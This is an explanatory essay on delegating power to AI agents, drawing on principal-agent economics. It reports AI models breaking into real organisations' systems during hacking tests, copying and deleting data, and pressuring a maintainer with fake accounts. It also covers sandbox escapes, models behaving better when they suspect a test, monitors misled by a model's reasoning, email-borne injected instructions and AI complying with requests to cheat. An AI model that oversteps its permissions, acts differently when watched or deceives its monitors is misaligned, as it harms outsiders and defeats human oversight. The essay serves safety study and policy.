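Uncertainty about an agent's aims calls for a tighter limit. If an agent that can handle every job is certain to overspend by $25,000, the best limit is $75,000. If it is equally likely to overspend by nothing or by $50,000, the average overspend is the same, but the best limit falls to about $65,000. Uncertainty about the conditions the agent will face can have the opposite effect. In the flood-barrier example, a town that knew less about the river did better to give its agency more discretion.

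The model can also include an AI monitor that is less capable than the agent but knows how biased the agent is. Suppose the monitor is biased toward spending $10,000 too much, and the agent will overspend by either nothing or $30,000. The company can let the monitor approve or reject use of the agent, set the agent's spending limits, or design the agent's rewards. If the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9 percent, simple approval is best for the company. Between about 9 and 12 percent, the monitor should set the limits. Above about 12 percent, the monitor should design the rewards, even though it will use them to get the spending it prefers.

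Rewards are unusually powerful when the agent is an AI system because, unlike an official's bonus, they need not cost money. Bergemann and colleagues show that the company could even cancel out the monitor's bias by letting the monitor choose only from a carefully designed list of rewards. The list deters the monitor from misreporting the agent's bias because the agent would then sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. This safeguard would be alarming in real life because a monitor might misreport by mistake and trigger such an action.

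The analysis covers a single round of testing and action. Real agents take long sequences of actions, and their principals can change the rules along the way. An agent may also be unsure whether it is being tested. That uncertainty could discipline it, or it could help the agent behave well only when it thinks someone is watching.

### AI systems as officials

Replacing officials with AI systems could end much everyday corruption. A system that weighed trucks in Aceh and issued the tickets would gain nothing from a driver's bribe. AI systems might also follow their superiors' instructions more faithfully than officials do. If each step in the earlier four-step chain of delegation carried out 99 percent of its instructions instead of 90, voters would get 96 percent of what they intended instead of 66. But the systems would carry out a corrupt minister's orders just as faithfully.

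Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a broader version of this argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a huge company has always needed thousands of people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit by doing the work of soldiers, civil servants and judges. A small group could then carry out projects that most people would find abhorrent.

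Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 100 officials, each of whom has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.6 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only five officials, the chance that all five obey is 77 percent. Adding more copies of the same AI model wouldn't bring that chance back down, since the copies would probably all obey or all refuse.

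Human officials don't decide independently either. They fear the same punishments and watch what their colleagues do, and many brutal governments have found enough people to obey them. An AI model that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger restraint than frightened officials, because it has no family to threaten. But whoever controls the model could retrain it, or build in a secret loyalty from the start.

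Hadshar also thinks citizens could lose their influence more gradually. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, which gives the public some power over them. If AI systems did most valuable work, a government could live on revenue from the AI industry, much as some autocracies live on oil. Elections might continue while a few people controlled the choice of candidates and the information voters saw.

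Qureshi objected that people would be unlikely to give up political rights they had fought for, and that past totalitarian regimes had eventually fallen. Almost everyone, including many powerful people, would also lose from an extreme concentration of power and so has reason to prevent it. Hadshar replied that events might move too quickly for institutions to respond, that people might not notice until late, and that newly rich elites might have little desire to resist. These points show how resistance could fail, but not that it probably would. She also said that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its late-2025 level.

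Her preferred remedies include giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists AI systems as good as the executive's, and making AI companies and governments disclose more about their capabilities and deals. She is wary of a single national or international project to develop AI, because whoever controlled it would have few rivals. Auditors could inspect models for secret loyalties, though she warns that this might only change which group seizes power. Lawmakers could also require an AI system that replaces an official to refuse any order the official would have had to refuse. Somebody outside the executive would then need the right to inspect the system, both at the start and after each change the government made.

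## What has happened when AI agents were given power to act

An AI agent's power depends on how much it can do unaided and on what its principals give it access to. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks. On METR's mostly software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

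METR can check the answers to these newer tasks, and a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. But longer tasks give an agent more discretion. Someone who delegates an hour's work can check the result soon, whereas an agent on a 27-hour task may take hundreds of steps before it produces anything to check.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by an outside company,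 Irregular, left them connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Its reasoning kept describing the systems as simulated |
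| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | It stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

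In July, Anthropic had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and says the models were reckless to persist with a task despite the risk of harm.

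Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to conceal anything or had pursued any aim beyond the exercise. So this wasn't abuse by the definition used for mayors and regulators, because neither the agent nor a third party was meant to gain. The direct harm came from trying to complete the exercise, and it fell on outsiders who had never delegated anything to Claude. The condition G > pF is little help here, since the only apparent gain was a completed exercise.

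A company has an interest in finding that its product was reckless rather than disloyal, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also studied Mythos 5, after an incident in its own tests in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

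In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing that July.

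### Newer models overstep less often

Anthropic also tests its models in a closed-off computing environment, or sandbox, that it has deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

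Agents overstepped less often as the models became more capable, so greater ability doesn't have to make an agent overstep more. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic found that adding certain exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the drop in overstepping.

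In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The incidents also made Anthropic less confident about its models in general. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

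A low rate of overstepping can still produce many incidents if people use agents widely. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a year, and one in 1,000 leaves a gap like those in the weakened sandbox. An agent that exploits 39 percent of such gaps will overstep 390 times a year. At 3.1 percent it will overstep 31 times, and the company will have to find those 31 cases among a million tasks.

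### Agents that suspect a test

Brazil's mayors could not predict their audits, so they had a reason to behave throughout their terms. An AI model that can recognise a test lacks that reason to behave the rest of the time, and its test results may be a poor guide to what it does in actual use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 34 percent of the jobs that seem real to it and 7 percent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, testers will see shortcuts in about 8 percent of cases:

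0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34 = 8.1

A model that took shortcuts 8 percent of the time everywhere would get the same test result. But in real use, the suspicious model would take shortcuts about four times as often as that model, unless it mistook its real work for a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took a tempting shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a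 test without the extra line, in which case the true gap between its behaviour when it suspects a test and when it doesn't is wider than these figures show.

An agent that suspects its situation is artificial does not always behave better. During its break-in, Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as simulated and went on attacking them. An agent may behave better when it thinks its conduct is being tested, but worse when it thinks the people involved aren't real. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that suspicion always makes a model look better than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model has described the situation as simulated.

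Anthropic's researchers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, both in its internal activity and in its writing. In 43 percent of the conversations they audited, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this seemed to affect a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how much of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox test would carry over to real work, though the fall is large enough that some of it probably would.

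Developers also used Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated those same models, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. This resembles letting a mayor help set up the audit of his own office. It may be harmless, but it makes the principals' view of the agent somewhat less independent.

Better monitoring of agents' real work would make tests less important, but monitoring is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something wrong, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

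### Which principal comes first

An AI agent usually has three principals: the developer that trained it, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. AI developers publish rules that rank these principals, whereas federal agencies must decide for themselves what to do when Congress and the president disagree.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from the deploying business, then those from the user. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the higher-ranked one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives most trust to Anthropic and least to the user, but describes this order as loose. It lets Claude refuse Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical. It also gives users some protections that a business cannot remove.

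Suppose a bank tells its AI assistant not to discuss other banks' loans, and a customer asks for a comparison. Under both sets of rules, the assistant should normally follow the bank's instruction. Anthropic's rules add that Claude should tell the customer it can't help with that, so the customer can look elsewhere. If the bank instead ordered Claude to claim that no cheaper loan existed, Claude should refuse, because a business may limit what Claude does for users but may not use Claude against them.

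Suppose the customer asks the assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to transfer $5,000 to a stranger. Under both companies' rules, the assistant should treat that instruction as information, with no authority of its own. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an older model to rank instructions by their source, which made it much more resistant to hostile instructions, though not immune.

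A fixed ranking makes it harder to play an agent's principals off against one another, but it doesn't give power to the people who bear the consequences. For example, the customer has the most to lose from bad advice about a loan but ranks lowest, while the developer, who writes the rules, ranks highest.

A ranking of principals also can't help when none of them has given the relevant instruction. In the Claude break-ins, the principals' instructions didn't conflict, because nobody had told the models which systems to leave alone. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The people whose systems it attacked had no place in the ranking.

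### When the principal wants to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 experiments on how delegating to AI affects the principal's own honesty. More than 8,000 people took part. In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. They earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

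People cheated more when they could get a machine to misreport die rolls without explicitly telling it to. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75 percent were honest if they had to write explicit rules, such as "when the die shows 2, report 6", but only 12 to 16 percent were if they just had to choose a goal on a scale between accuracy and profit.

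This kind of delegation seems to lower M, the shame of stealing, in the earlier condition G > pF + M. The gain from cheating and the chance of getting caught stay the same, but asking an AI for profit feels less like lying than typing a false number does.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an AI model. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat fully. The human agents who refused gave up money by doing so.

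Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 managers each ask their assistant for a false expense report. If the assistants are people who agree 30 percent of the time, the company gets 12 false reports. If they are AI agents that agree 90 percent of the time, it gets 36, even though the managers are no more dishonest.

Warnings against cheating reduced the machines' compliance with requests to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was a specific ban on cheating in that task, placed in the user's message. A dishonest manager has no reason to write such a ban, so the business would have to add it automatically and foresee each way of cheating. The experiments also had small stakes and used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may refuse more often. The difference between setting rules and setting goals may persist as models change, because it depends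 on people rather than on the model.

### Restraints with some evidence behind them

The best-supported restraint is to give an agent no more access than its task needs. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. No experiment established this, but a model needs a connection to a company's systems to break into them. The limit has to be built into the system itself. In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but the connection was still open.

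Narrow permissions make an agent less useful. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it might underestimate what the agents can do. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

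Developers can also give an agent more freedom with some principals than with others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking or in biology, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. This arrangement protects the public better against dishonest users than against mistakes by approved ones.

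Keeping records of what an agent does has had mixed results. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that check actions live and can block them caught the incidents reliably. Some newer monitors, which review an agent's reasoning afterwards, caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that no real people were at risk. Anthropic already knew what the monitors needed to find when it ran these tests. The results suggest that a record should include the agent's actions and their effects, because the agent's own explanation may be misleading.

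Records also help only if someone reads them. Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 Opus 4.6 break-in until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a group that included the break-in. It then searched roughly 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. Few organisations could check so many records, and Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to check the others.

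### Restraints that are still proposals

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, argues that an agent's freedom should depend on the task, with stricter limits where mistakes are hard to undo or results are hard to check. For instance, an agent might draft any email but need permission to send one.

An AI agent that asked permission for everything would take up too much of people's time. Suppose a purchasing agent places 200 orders a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If the person checks only orders over $500, and there are ten of those, it takes 50 minutes. The company could still lose up to $95,000 a day on the other 190, so it would also need a daily spending limit.

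Tomašev and colleagues also want every delegation to specify who is responsible for the outcome. A company could do this by naming one person for each agent. This would address the free-riding that Gailmard found among overseers, since nobody could assume that a colleague was watching. In the Claude incidents, one company ran the models and another had built the test environment, so naming someone to check the internet connection before each test would have been useful.

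A person named as responsible for AI agents can supervise only so many. Overseeing 40 agents in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to learn how many agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes. Until that is known, naming a responsible person may only establish who is to blame. That person also needs the power to stop the agent.

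Limits on passing authority to other agents are the least tested. Tomašev and colleagues worry about chains in which one agent instructs a second, which instructs a third. Each may carry out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can spread down the chain without any agent questioning it. They propose that agents learn to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous in context. However, people might tire of an agent that asks too often and start approving its requests without reading them.

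Spending limits need particular care when agents can create helpers. If a company lets an agent spend $1,000, and the agent gives each of ten helpers the same limit, the company could lose $10,000 through the helpers alone. A safer rule would make the agent and its helpers share the original $1,000 and prevent any of them from giving a helper access it doesn't have itself. The Claude break-ins provide little evidence of how well such a rule would work, because each involved an agent working alone.
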